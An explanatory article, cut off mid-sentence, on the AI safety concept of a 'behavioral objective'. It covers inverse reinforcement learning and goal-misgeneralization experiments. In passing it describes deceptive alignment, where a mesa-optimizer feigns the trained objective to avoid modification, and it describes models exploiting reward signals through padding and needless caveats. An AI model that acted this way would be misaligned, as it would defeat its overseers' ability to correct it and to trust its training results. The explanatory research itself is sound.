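# Behavioral objective: the goal a system's behavior appears to pursue

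## What the term means, and how it differs from the base objective and the mesa-objective

In AI safety research, a behavioral objective is the objective that a system's behavior appears to optimize. Someone who watches a chess program play and concludes that it is trying to checkmate its opponent has ascribed a behavioral objective to it, without looking at its code or asking its developers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term because "the system's objective" can also mean the criterion that developers trained the system on (the base objective) or the criterion, if there is one, that the system uses internally to choose what to do (the mesa-objective). All of these can agree throughout training and then differ afterward.

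Machine learning engineers set up a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and an objective function that scores how well the model does. Training gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the score, so engineers do not write out the model's behavior line by line. In reinforcement learning, the model is an agent that acts step by step in an environment, and the score comes from a reward, a number the agent receives as it acts. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Training finds a policy that collects a lot of reward in the situations that training contains. Later situations may differ from these, which is called distributional shift. After a shift, an agent may act incompetently, or it may remain competent but pursue the wrong goal. Describing the second case requires more than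 one sense of "objective."

### Four definitions

The training process is an optimizer, since it searches for parameter settings that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the criterion it uses to score the settings the base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected return, roughly the total reward the agent can expect to collect. Developers either write the base objective themselves or train a separate model to compute it.

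A trained system may itself be an optimizer. In the strict sense used here, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Chess programs with a hand-coded search through possible moves qualify by design. If training produces such a search inside a neural network, the whole network, not just the part that searches, is called a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion by which it ranks its options is its *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is a Greek prefix used here as the opposite of "meta", because this optimizer sits one level below the training process.) The mesa-objective is whatever internal criterion happened to produce good scores in training, and nobody writes it down.

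Many models have no mesa-objective. A model that stores a separate answer for every possible input never searches for anything, and a few simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe. It is harder to tell whether a large neural network has a mesa-objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" conceded in 2019 that nobody could easily check whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer, partly because researchers could see so little inside networks and partly because "optimizer" had no general and precise definition.

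Informally, the behavioral objective is the objective that a system's behavior appears to optimize. Hubinger and colleagues define it more formally as the objective that "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" would recover. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as starting from a policy, or from demonstrations of one, and trying to recover a reward function. "Perfect" is a strong idealization, because any such method needs an assumed model of how the agent chooses, and even then, according to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), a whole set of rewards fits the same policy.

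| | What fixes it | Which systems have one |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the designers want | Systems that somebody built for a purpose |
| Base objective | The training set-up | Systems that come out of training |
| Mesa-objective | The internal computation | Mesa-optimizers only |
| Behavioral objective | The behavior | Arguably everything, though it may be trivial |

The behavioral objective therefore applies much more widely than the mesa-objective. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. He guessed that it consisted mostly of heuristics, with little search and no very coherent mesa-objective. It still had a clear behavioral objective, winning the game, because training had selected the heuristics for winning. When the host, Daniel Filan, suggested a thermostat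 as another example, Hubinger was less sure. He said a thermostat does "kind of" have the objective of holding the temperature steady, but he considered it an edge case because it is so simple.

### The bottle cap

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so good results alone cannot make something an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but they do not count it as an optimizer because it runs no search. A human designer searched through possible ways of closing a bottle and found the cap.

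They answer that the cap arguably has a behavioral objective, and so does a brick. But the appropriate objective may be just a function that returns 1 if the system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. The cap scores perfectly on this in every situation, since anything it does counts as success. The objective doesn't help with prediction, because one must already know what the cap will do to work out how it will maximize the objective.

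For the formal construction, the authors cite *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who used the same trick to show that a reward function for good behavior exists in principle. Their function gives a reward only if the agent's actual history belongs to the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as its user wants. As long as that set is not empty, a policy that is optimal for this reward behaves well. It is thus very easy to find some reward function that matches a pattern of behavior, so calling behavior "goal-directed" is informative only when the goal does more than restate the behavior.

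### The reward-result gap

The idea of a behavioral objective also comes from Leike and colleagues, who used another name for it. They proposed a way to train agents for tasks where nobody can write down a good reward function. A *reward model* learns from a user's feedback what the user wants, and the agent trains on the rewards that this model computes. One potential problem they listed was a "reward-result gap", a difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. They described the recovered function as the one "the agent *seems* to be optimizing".

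Such a gap can appear even if the reward model is exactly right. Rewards may be too rare for the agent to learn much from them, or training may stall because its settings were poorly chosen. The agent may explore too little and never find the best policy. Its inputs may also change for some outside reason.

Hubinger and colleagues renamed the two sides of the reward-result gap. They called the reward model the base objective, which in general need not be a learned model, and they called the reward function recovered from the agent's behavior the behavioral objective. Between the two they added the mesa-objective, which is a mesa-optimizer's internal criterion. If the mesa-objective differs from the base objective, that difference causes the behavioral objective to differ from the base objective too. This is only one kind of reward-result gap, since an agent that explored too little can have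 a gap without any internal goal that differs from the base objective.

The intended goal is a separate concept from the base, mesa- and behavioral objectives. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to move a mug. Its designers want the mug in its new place within a certain time, with the mug and everything around it unbroken. They give the robot a formula, which might encourage it to keep its distance from other objects and penalize it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. Rudner and Toner call what the designers want the "ideal specification", which is the intended goal, and they call the formula the "design specification", which is the base objective. Their "revealed specification" is close to the behavioral objective, but it refers to the observed behavior itself, not to an objective inferred from that behavior. Their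 scheme has no counterpart to the mesa-objective.

They also recount the case of a boat in a racing video game that learned to loop endlessly in a harbor, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. The behavioral objective (collect points) matches the base objective rather well, but the base objective doesn't match the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues call closing that gap outer alignment, and they reserve inner alignment for closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. They blur this distinction in one place, where they paraphrase the reward-result gap as the difference between what programmers want and what the algorithm observably does. By their own definitions, they should compare what the algorithm does with what the programmers trained it on.

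### The red-door maze

Their main illustration of how objectives can differ is a thought experiment about an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze the doors are red, so another function, 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, gives the same scores throughout training. If the agent is then put in mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors, it might reliably go to the blue doors, or just as reliably to the red objects. They add in a footnote that it might also fail to get anywhere.

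The three objectives depend on what is inside the agent. Hubinger and colleagues discuss door-seeking and red-seeking. The last row below extends their example to an agent without any search, but their definitions are enough to classify it.

| What is inside the agent | Base objective | Mesa-objective | Behavioral objective in the training mazes | Behavioral objective in the new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
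| A search for routes to doors | Reach a door | Reach a door | Doors and red things fit equally well | Reach a door |
| A search for routes to red things | Reach a door | Reach something red | Doors and red things fit equally well | Reach something red |
| Learned reflexes that steer toward red, no search | Reach a door | None | Doors and red things fit equally well | Reach something red, for as long as the reflexes work |

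The training set-up defines the base objective, so moving the agent to a different environment does not change it. An agent that ends up at a red object in a blue-door maze still scores 0 on that objective.

The agent with reflexes has no mesa-objective that could differ from the base objective, yet in the new mazes it may do exactly what the red-seeking searcher does. So an agent that competently pursues the wrong thing is not necessarily a mesa-optimizer. The two agents might behave differently later, for example in a maze with an unfamiliar layout, where a search could still find a route but the reflexes could not. If the reflexes fail badly enough, the objective that best describes the agent's behavior becomes more like the bottle cap's.

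Whether the red-seeking agent's behavioral objective changed when the doors turned blue depends on what "behavior" covers. Leike and colleagues recover the reward function from the agent's policy, and a policy covers situations the agent has not yet met. On that reading, the agent's behavioral objective was "reach something red" all along, though nobody could tell from the training mazes. If behavior means only what observers have seen so far, the objective was undetermined until the doors changed color.

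### From mesa-objective to behavior

Why would an agent go to red objects when training rewarded it for reaching doors? Hubinger and colleagues answer with a claim about causes: in a mesa-optimizer, it is the mesa-objective that determines the behavioral objective. They summarize the relation between the base objective and the mesa-objective in two lines, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy of a network with those parameters:

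$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

The left-hand expression describes training, and the right-hand one describes what the network does when it runs. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Training compares networks by how well their policies score on the base objective. It does not look at the mesa-objective, which matters only through the policy it leads to.
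2. Once training ends, the parameters stay put. The agent's actions now depend on those parameters and on its inputs, and the base objective has no further part in producing them. Developers could delete the reward function and the agent would act no differently.
3. In a mesa-optimizer, the parameters encode a search that ranks options by the mesa-objective, so the actions that come out are ones that score high on it.
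4. An observer who infers an objective from those actions should therefore arrive at the mesa-objective.

Training selected this network because its outputs scored well on the base objective, so they will keep scoring well in familiar situations. After a distributional shift, though, the authors expect its behavior to serve the mesa-objective more reliably than the base objective, because the network computes its actions from the mesa-objective.

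Step 2 assumes that training stops, but some systems keep learning while in use. Hubinger argued on AXRP that this changes less than it seems to, because only earlier training has shaped the network when it processes a new input, and any correction comes after it has acted on that input.

Step 4 is less certain. The equations assume that the agent finds the best policy for its mesa-objective, but Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that does not. Their example is a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up stops existing. An observer who saw it cleaning diligently would infer that it wanted a clean room, and would be surprised when the robot learned the truth and stopped. The robot's behavior came from its mesa-objective together with a false belief, so "determines" is too strong unless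 the agent's beliefs and abilities are also held fixed. The same is true of deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer serves the base objective during training, despite having a different mesa-objective, only because it expects this to protect its own objective from modification.

A mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective is more than a list of its actions only if its internal search produces behavior that pushes consistently in some direction. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this a reasonable assumption, but says in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. If search is not sufficient, a mesa-optimizer could behave so erratically that no useful objective describes it. If search is not necessary, systems like OpenAI Five, as Hubinger pictures it, can pursue goals coherently without a mesa-objective, and some critics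 have concluded that the distinction between mesa-objective and behavioral objective is not very useful. By 2021, Hubinger was more cautious, saying on AXRP that in most cases where a model has a meaningful mesa-objective, one "would hope" that the definitions make the behavioral objective basically the same.

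## Can an objective be recovered from behavior?

The behavioral objective can match the mesa-objective only if behavior determines an objective. Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioral objective as the one that "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover, so their definition leaves open whatever IRL cannot settle.

### What goes in and what comes out

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024), an early application of IRL to language models, describes the input of IRL as a set of trajectories (sequences of states and the actions an agent took in them) and the output as the reward function that best explains them. IRL also requires a description of the environment (where each action can lead, and with what probability) and a *behavioral model*, a rule for how an agent with a given reward would act. The simplest rule is that the agent acts optimally.

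Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000 which rewards fit a policy under that rule. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for an environment with a finite number of states, where the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $R$ if and only if, for every action $a$,

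$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

- $R$ is a list of numbers, one for each state.
- $P_a$ is a square table. Its row for a state gives the probability of each possible next state if the agent takes action $a$ there.
- $P_\pi$ is the same kind of table for the policy. Each row comes from the table of whichever action the policy picks in that state.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Each step of waiting multiplies the worth of a reward by $\gamma$.
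- $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged.

The expression is easiest to read from right to left. The inverse equals the sum $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, so multiplying it by $R$ gives the total discounted reward from each state if the agent follows the policy forever. Multiplying that by $P_\pi$ gives the expected value of the next state if the agent follows the policy now. Multiplying by $P_a$ instead gives the expected value if it takes action $a$ once and then returns to the policy. The inequality has to hold in every row, so there is no state where a single departure from the policy increases the expected value.

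Once the environment and the policy are known, only $R$ is unknown, and the condition becomes a list of linear inequalities. The rewards that satisfy them always form a region rather than a single point, and this region includes every constant reward. If every state gives a reward of $c$, then every state has value $c/(1-\gamma)$ and the difference in value between any two actions is 0, so every policy is optimal.

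### Scale, shift and too few environments

Amin and Singh separate two sources of ambiguity. *Representational unidentifiability* arises because different rewards can express the same incentives. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes which policies are optimal. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) if we subtract 1 from each and then divide by 3. This ambiguity doesn't undermine the idea of a behavioral objective, because no prediction about behavior depends on it.

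They put the constant reward under the same heading, but it is more troublesome. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes might happen to act exactly like one that wants to reach doors, and no experiment could expose it. Amin and Singh get around this by definition. An algorithm succeeds, in their sense, if it recovers every non-constant reward up to scale and shift, and it may output anything if the true reward is constant. So their version of IRL presupposes that the system has a goal and does not test whether it has one. (Some other methods put a prior probability on the system being a mere device.)

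*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when behavior in the observed environments fits two substantively different rewards. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a grid that always takes a shortest path to square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may also be mildly rewarding, so that the agent passes through y whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. Rearranging the walls can show which explanation is right. The red-door maze has the same ambiguity, and resolving it requires a maze with blue doors.

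Amin and Singh prove that experimental unidentifiability disappears if the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities. Their algorithm first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. In each remaining state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. Adjusting $\alpha$ until the agent switches its choice shows where the state lies between worst and best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the desired precision.

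But the theorem needs many assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in every environment. There must be a finite number of states, and the states and their rewards must stay fixed. The experimenter must see the agent's whole policy in each environment and be able to change the environment at will, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic.

They also tried a restricted case, in which the experimenter could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, all of the many combinations of maze and method they tried misestimated some square's reward by more than 5, which is half the largest reward.

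Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that observing behavior in two environments can be enough to recover a reward. The two agents observed have the same reward but different surroundings or discount factors, both known to the observer. They act optimally apart from a known tendency to vary their actions. The observer does not know how much each state is worth to each agent, which leaves two unknowns per state. The reward can be recovered, up to a harmless added constant, exactly when a matrix built from the two environments has rank equal to the total number of these unknowns minus one.

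But they also prove that no number of agents is enough if some part of the state changes independently of everything the agent does, as the weather might. An agent that likes sunshine and one that doesn't care will act alike as long as neither can affect the weather. This matters for distributional shift, because a previously hidden preference could start to affect behavior if the agent gained control over something new.

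### An example with two doors

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching door A, $x$ for reaching door B, and nothing for anything else. The episode ends when it reaches either door. An observer who wants to know $x$ assumes that the agent is optimal and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

With A 5 steps away and B 3 steps away, the agent goes to A. Ignoring ties, this means $0.9^5 > 0.9^3 x$, so $x < 0.81$. The observer then moves B to 2 steps away, keeping A at 5, and the agent goes to B. Now $0.9^2 x > 0.9^5$, so $x > 0.729$. The two choices place $x$ between 0.729 and 0.81, but only if the discount is 0.9 per step.

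| Assumed discount | From choosing A at 5 steps over B at 3 | From choosing B at 2 steps over A at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $x < 0.81$ | $x > 0.729$ |
| 0.8 | $x < 0.64$ | $x > 0.512$ |

The two ranges don't overlap. Moving the doors again would not narrow either range, because the agent's choice depends only on how many extra steps A takes, and steps come in whole numbers. If A is $k$ steps farther than B, the agent prefers B exactly when $x > \gamma^k$. An agent with discount 0.9 and $x = 0.75$ therefore makes the same choice in every such layout as one with discount 0.8 and $x = 0.55$. Both go to A if it is at most 2 steps farther than B, and to B otherwise.

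A gamble can remove the need to make an assumption about the agent's discount. If both doors are at the same distance, and the route to A succeeds only with probability $p$ and otherwise ends the episode with nothing, the discount cancels and the agent prefers B when $x > p$. Amin and Singh's gambles work in the same way. However, the observer has to rely more heavily on the assumption that the agent weighs probabilities correctly.

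### If the agent may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows how the agent chooses. They split a policy into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that maps a reward to a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, bias and error. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

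Without further restrictions, every reward fits. For any $R$ there is a planner that turns it into $\pi$, for instance one that puts out $\pi$ no matter what reward it gets. Three "degenerate" pairs are especially simple:

| Planner | Reward | Why the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| Always puts out the observed policy | 0 everywhere | The planner ignores the reward |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | $R_\pi$: 1 for the action the agent actually takes, 0 for any other | The observed action is the one that pays |
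| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-R_\pi$: −1 for the action the agent actually takes, 0 for any other | The observed action is the one that pays least |

The reward $R_\pi$ is the bottle cap's trivial objective, applied one step at a time. It fits the agent's behavior even if we assume the agent is optimal, since an agent that earns 1 at every step cannot do better. Amin and Singh exclude most such rewards by attaching rewards to states rather than actions, but this restriction is a choice about what may count as an objective and does not follow from the agent's behavior.

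One might hope to rule out strange pairs by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and argue that the preference does not help:

1. Any pair that fits yields the policy, if one applies the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. So they are hardly more complex than the policy, which puts them among the simplest pairs that fit.
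3. A sensible account of a person has to specify much more than the policy, such as how strong each bias is and which actions count as mistakes. So it is probably more complex than the degenerate pairs.

The first two steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account had a one-character name, but that would build the answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann give only qualitative arguments for the third step, which they state as a conjecture. They also prove that any sensible pair has a mirror image of about the same complexity, with the reward reversed and a planner that reverses it back. For example, a person who eats well and avoids pain could be interpreted as hating food, loving pain and reliably failing to get what they want.

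More data cannot help, because the argument holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake. People who judge each other's motives must already share some of these assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument concerns what a person really wants, so it may not undermine behavioral objectives, which are only what a system *appears* to optimize. An observer could fairly reject $R_\pi$ because, like the bottle cap's objective, it is useless for prediction. The mirror image makes all the same predictions as the sensible pair, but people conventionally describe a system by the outcomes it is good at reaching, which rules the mirror image out.

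That convention is usually harmless, but it favors the wrong explanation of the cleaning robot with the false belief about dirt. Two combinations of goal and beliefs plausibly explain the robot's policy. It could want a clean room and have correct beliefs, or it could want less stuff and have a false belief.

### Why "perfect" does not settle it

The forum-post version of Hubinger and colleagues' work introduced the definition by perfect IRL with the words "more formally". A reader objected that it was very far from a formal definition. The reader asked whether perfect IRL assumes that the agent is optimal or allows for biases, how to determine which actions were available to the agent, and how to break ties between rewards that fit the training data equally well. One of the authors replied that the reader was completely right and that they hadn't meant to write "more formally". The glossary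 to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* still introduces the same definition with "Formally".

The objection is correct, and a better algorithm would not overcome it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) analyzes behavioral models instead of particular algorithms, so its results apply to every algorithm that relies on a given model. For each of the most common models, Skalse works out exactly which rewards someone could not tell apart even if they knew the whole policy. Skalse also proves necessary and sufficient conditions for how far an agent may depart from the assumed model before the inference goes wrong.

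Those conditions matter because the assumed model is nearly always somewhat wrong. Skalse argues that no realistic model of human choice will be free of error, so we need to know how wrong the inferred reward can be when the model is only slightly wrong. In the two-door example, assuming a discount of 0.8 when the true one is 0.9 moves the estimate of $x$ from about 0.77 to about 0.58, and an observer can't detect the mistake from the agent's choices between doors.

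The phrase "the behavioral objective" is shorthand for the objective that best fits a system's behavior, given a behavioral model, a class of candidate rewards and a set of environments. Two observers who choose these differently can infer different objectives from the same system without either making an error.

### Trying it on language models

Language models are in some ways easier to study than people because researchers can collect as many responses as they like and sometimes know what reward the models were trained on. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a learned reward model of the kind Leike and colleagues described.

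In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters to continue prompts without toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to infer the reward from behavior. For each prompt, they paired a continuation from the trained model with one from the original model, and assumed that the trained model tends to prefer the text with the higher reward. Each candidate reward was a weighted sum of text features. The method produces a probability distribution over the weights rather than one best guess, so a wide distribution means that many different rewards still fit the behavior.

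The researchers fed in the data in five rounds, and with a 1-billion-parameter model, the distribution over possible rewards narrowed each round. A logarithmic measure of its spread was −196 when they inferred the reward in a single round and −897 when they used all five in sequence. The two versions had similar accuracy, so a reward can predict preferences well even when many quite different rewards would predict them equally well.

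The inferred rewards had different effects when Bou and colleagues used them to retrain the original model. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and stopping abruptly. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the classifier itself, and the text stayed fluent. Unidentifiability therefore matters in practice, because rewards that fit past behavior equally well can produce different behavior when a new training run optimizes them.

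However, the narrowing shows only growing certainty among weighted sums of fixed features, under one assumed model of choice. An observer who assumed the wrong discount in the two-door example could also grow more certain about the wrong $x$. Results were weaker on helpfulness, a subtler task, where the inferred reward picked the trained model's response in about 73% of pairs.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start from the assumption that training raised the reward as far as possible, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. On that assumption the reward follows from the two models' probabilities:

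$$R(x,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $\tau$ a response, $\pi_E$ the trained model, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The term $Z$ depends only on the prompt. Beigi and colleagues train a separate network to tell the trained model's response apart from four by the original model, and use its scores as the recovered reward instead of computing this directly.

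The formula gives high reward to whatever the trained model does more often than it did before training. It is a graded version of $R_\pi$, and it can be applied to any two models, whatever made them differ. So recovering a reward this way is no evidence that the model pursues it, and that evidence has to come from tests of the recovered reward.

Beigi and colleagues ran two such tests on a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained with five known reward models in turn. The recovered rewards ranked responses much as the known ones did, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred these copies' responses to those of the models trained on the known rewards 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

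The retraining test bears more directly on the behavioral objective than the correlations do. The correlations compare the recovered reward with the base objective. If training had left a gap between the base and behavioral objectives, a perfect recovery of the behavioral objective would have correlated less well, so a correlation of 0.81 could reflect either an error in the method or a real difference in what the model learned. Retraining avoids this problem because it compares behavior with behavior, though several different rewards could pass the test. Beigi and colleagues accept this and seek only a reward that faithfully explains how training changed the model's behavior.

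They also broke the recovered rewards into features to find out what the models had learned to exploit. In a model whose training favored long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, including ones for restating points, adding needless caveats and padding lists. To single these out, however, they typically needed 100 to 500 responses already labeled as exploiting the reward. This makes the method less useful for finding a goal nobody has thought to look for.

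## The term in definitions of robustness and in experiments

Other definitions soon relied on the behavioral objective. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger (2020) used it to divide the question of whether an AI system will ever do something terrible into smaller questions that researchers could study separately.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no action that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
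| Intent alignment | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with humans |
| Objective robustness | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with the base objective |
| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioral objective, even after a distributional shift |
| Outer alignment | Every model that performs optimally on the base objective, given perfect training and unlimited data, is intent aligned |
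| Inner alignment | The optimal policy for a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective is impact aligned with the base objective |

Being impact aligned with the base objective presumably means doing nothing terrible by that objective's standard. Hubinger draws these implications:

1. If a mesa-optimizer is inner aligned, it is objective robust, because its behavioral objective should match its mesa-objective.
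2. Outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment. The base objective captures what people care about, and the behavioral objective stays in line with it.
3. Intent alignment and capability robustness together give impact alignment, because the agent has a good objective and pursues it competently.

The implications need not run backward. An agent that steers toward doors by reflex can be objective robust without being inner aligned, since it has no mesa-objective. (Demski (2021), in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, considers defining intent alignment through the mesa-objective instead.)

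Intent alignment and objective robustness both refer to the optimal policy for the behavioral objective, rather than to what the agent does. Hubinger explains that this policy is how the agent would behave if it never made "mistakes". A reviewer of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* tested the third implication on the example of an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds a dangerous system. The researcher has a good objective and still causes a catastrophe, so they must lack capability robustness, but the reviewer could not see in what sense. If the answer is that the researcher performs terribly on their own objective in this one situation, then "performs well" has to include avoiding every catastrophic mistake in every new situation, which is a demanding standard for any agent with limited information.

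### Can an agent fail at its own behavioral objective?

In 2021, researchers who had just run the CoinRun experiments (described below) pointed out a dilemma in these definitions that depends on what "perfect" IRL assumes about mistakes.

If the method used to recover the objective assumes that the agent acts optimally, then any behavior is perfect according to the recovered objective. For example, if the agent freezes in front of a blue door, freezing there is treated as its objective. No agent could then lack capability robustness, and every failure would be a failure of objective robustness. The recovered objective could also be as uninformative as the bottle cap's.

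If IRL instead corrects for mistakes, the agent at the blue door may have wanted to go through and failed. This is closer to what people mean by a goal, but someone has to decide which actions are mistakes and which reflect a strange preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no one can tell the two apart from behavior alone.

Using only a finite record of behavior doesn't help either. Many objectives fit what the agent did in training, as in the red-door maze, and the definitions were meant to cover what it does after a distributional shift.

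The dilemma shows that the line between capability and objective is not sharp, but people can often draw it well enough in practice. They already distinguish incompetence from bad intentions in each other. With an AI system they can also run experiments, such as giving it a little extra training to see whether it was capable of the intended task.

The CoinRun researchers set out an alternative that Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, had suggested. It frames the problem as generalization and divides it without mentioning the model's objective:

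- The base objective should produce the behavior we want in the training situations.
- The model should then behave acceptably in all other situations, and never catastrophically.

They restrict the base objective to training because the scores it would give elsewhere don't influence the model that training produces. Under this framing, failures lie on a spectrum from models that become inept to models that stay competent but work toward something unwanted. The competent failures are more worrying because a capable system can do far more damage than an inept one. The behavioral objective is still used to describe the competent end of the spectrum, but the definition of alignment no longer depends entirely on it.

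### CoinRun, mazes and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure. They say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the one it was trained on. They call the different reward the behavioral objective and the training reward the "intended objective". That second name is misleading, because the training reward is the base objective, not the intended goal. The boat that looped in the harbor is not a case of goal misgeneralization under this definition, because it scored well on its training reward.

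The experiments used games adapted from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games that automatically generates new levels to test generalization. Most of the agents trained on 100,000 levels, so they had plenty of practice with unfamiliar layouts.

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level.

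Agents missed the coin much less often when it was randomly placed in just 2% of training levels, and more randomization helped further. The researchers also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level reached it more often than that. "Run right" is therefore a good but incomplete summary of their behavior, since the coin still had some influence.

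The agent might have learned to go to the wall instead of to run right, so the researchers built levels where it could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall in 114 trials and kept going every time. This rules out "move to the wall" as the behavioral objective, though "get to the right-hand edge of the map" might still fit.

Each agent's network contains an *actor*, which picks actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. The critic had learned something different from the actor. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just left of the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have expected the agent to stop there.

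The same researchers trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then varied the training by placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner. Agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the target had no predictable position. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). Training did not establish whether color or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines.

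In "keys and chests", the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioral objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Pursuing keys had worked well in training because the agent needed them to open chests, and because they gave it a more frequent target.

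Language-model agents can show a similar attraction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a grid always reached its goal when it needed a key to unlock a door on the way, but keys with no function also influenced its route. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its prompt's instructions didn't fully override this.

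### Agents and devices

To tell a competent agent with the wrong goal from one that has broken down, Langosco and colleagues took a formal test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test compares two descriptions of a system. An "agent" description gives a goal and predicts that the system will act to achieve it, while a "device" description gives a rule that maps inputs to outputs.

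A system can be described as pursuing a goal or as a physical device, and which description works better depends on the system. Physics explains why a falling stone follows a parabola, which saying that the stone might "want" to reach the ground does not. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, includes a network that plays well without searching ahead. Described as a device, the network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win at Go" is a shorter description. A test that counts a system as an agent when the goal description works better can therefore include systems that run no search, unlike the definition of a mesa-optimizer.

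To apply the test, one observes a trajectory $\tau$ and computes how probable it was under each kind of description:

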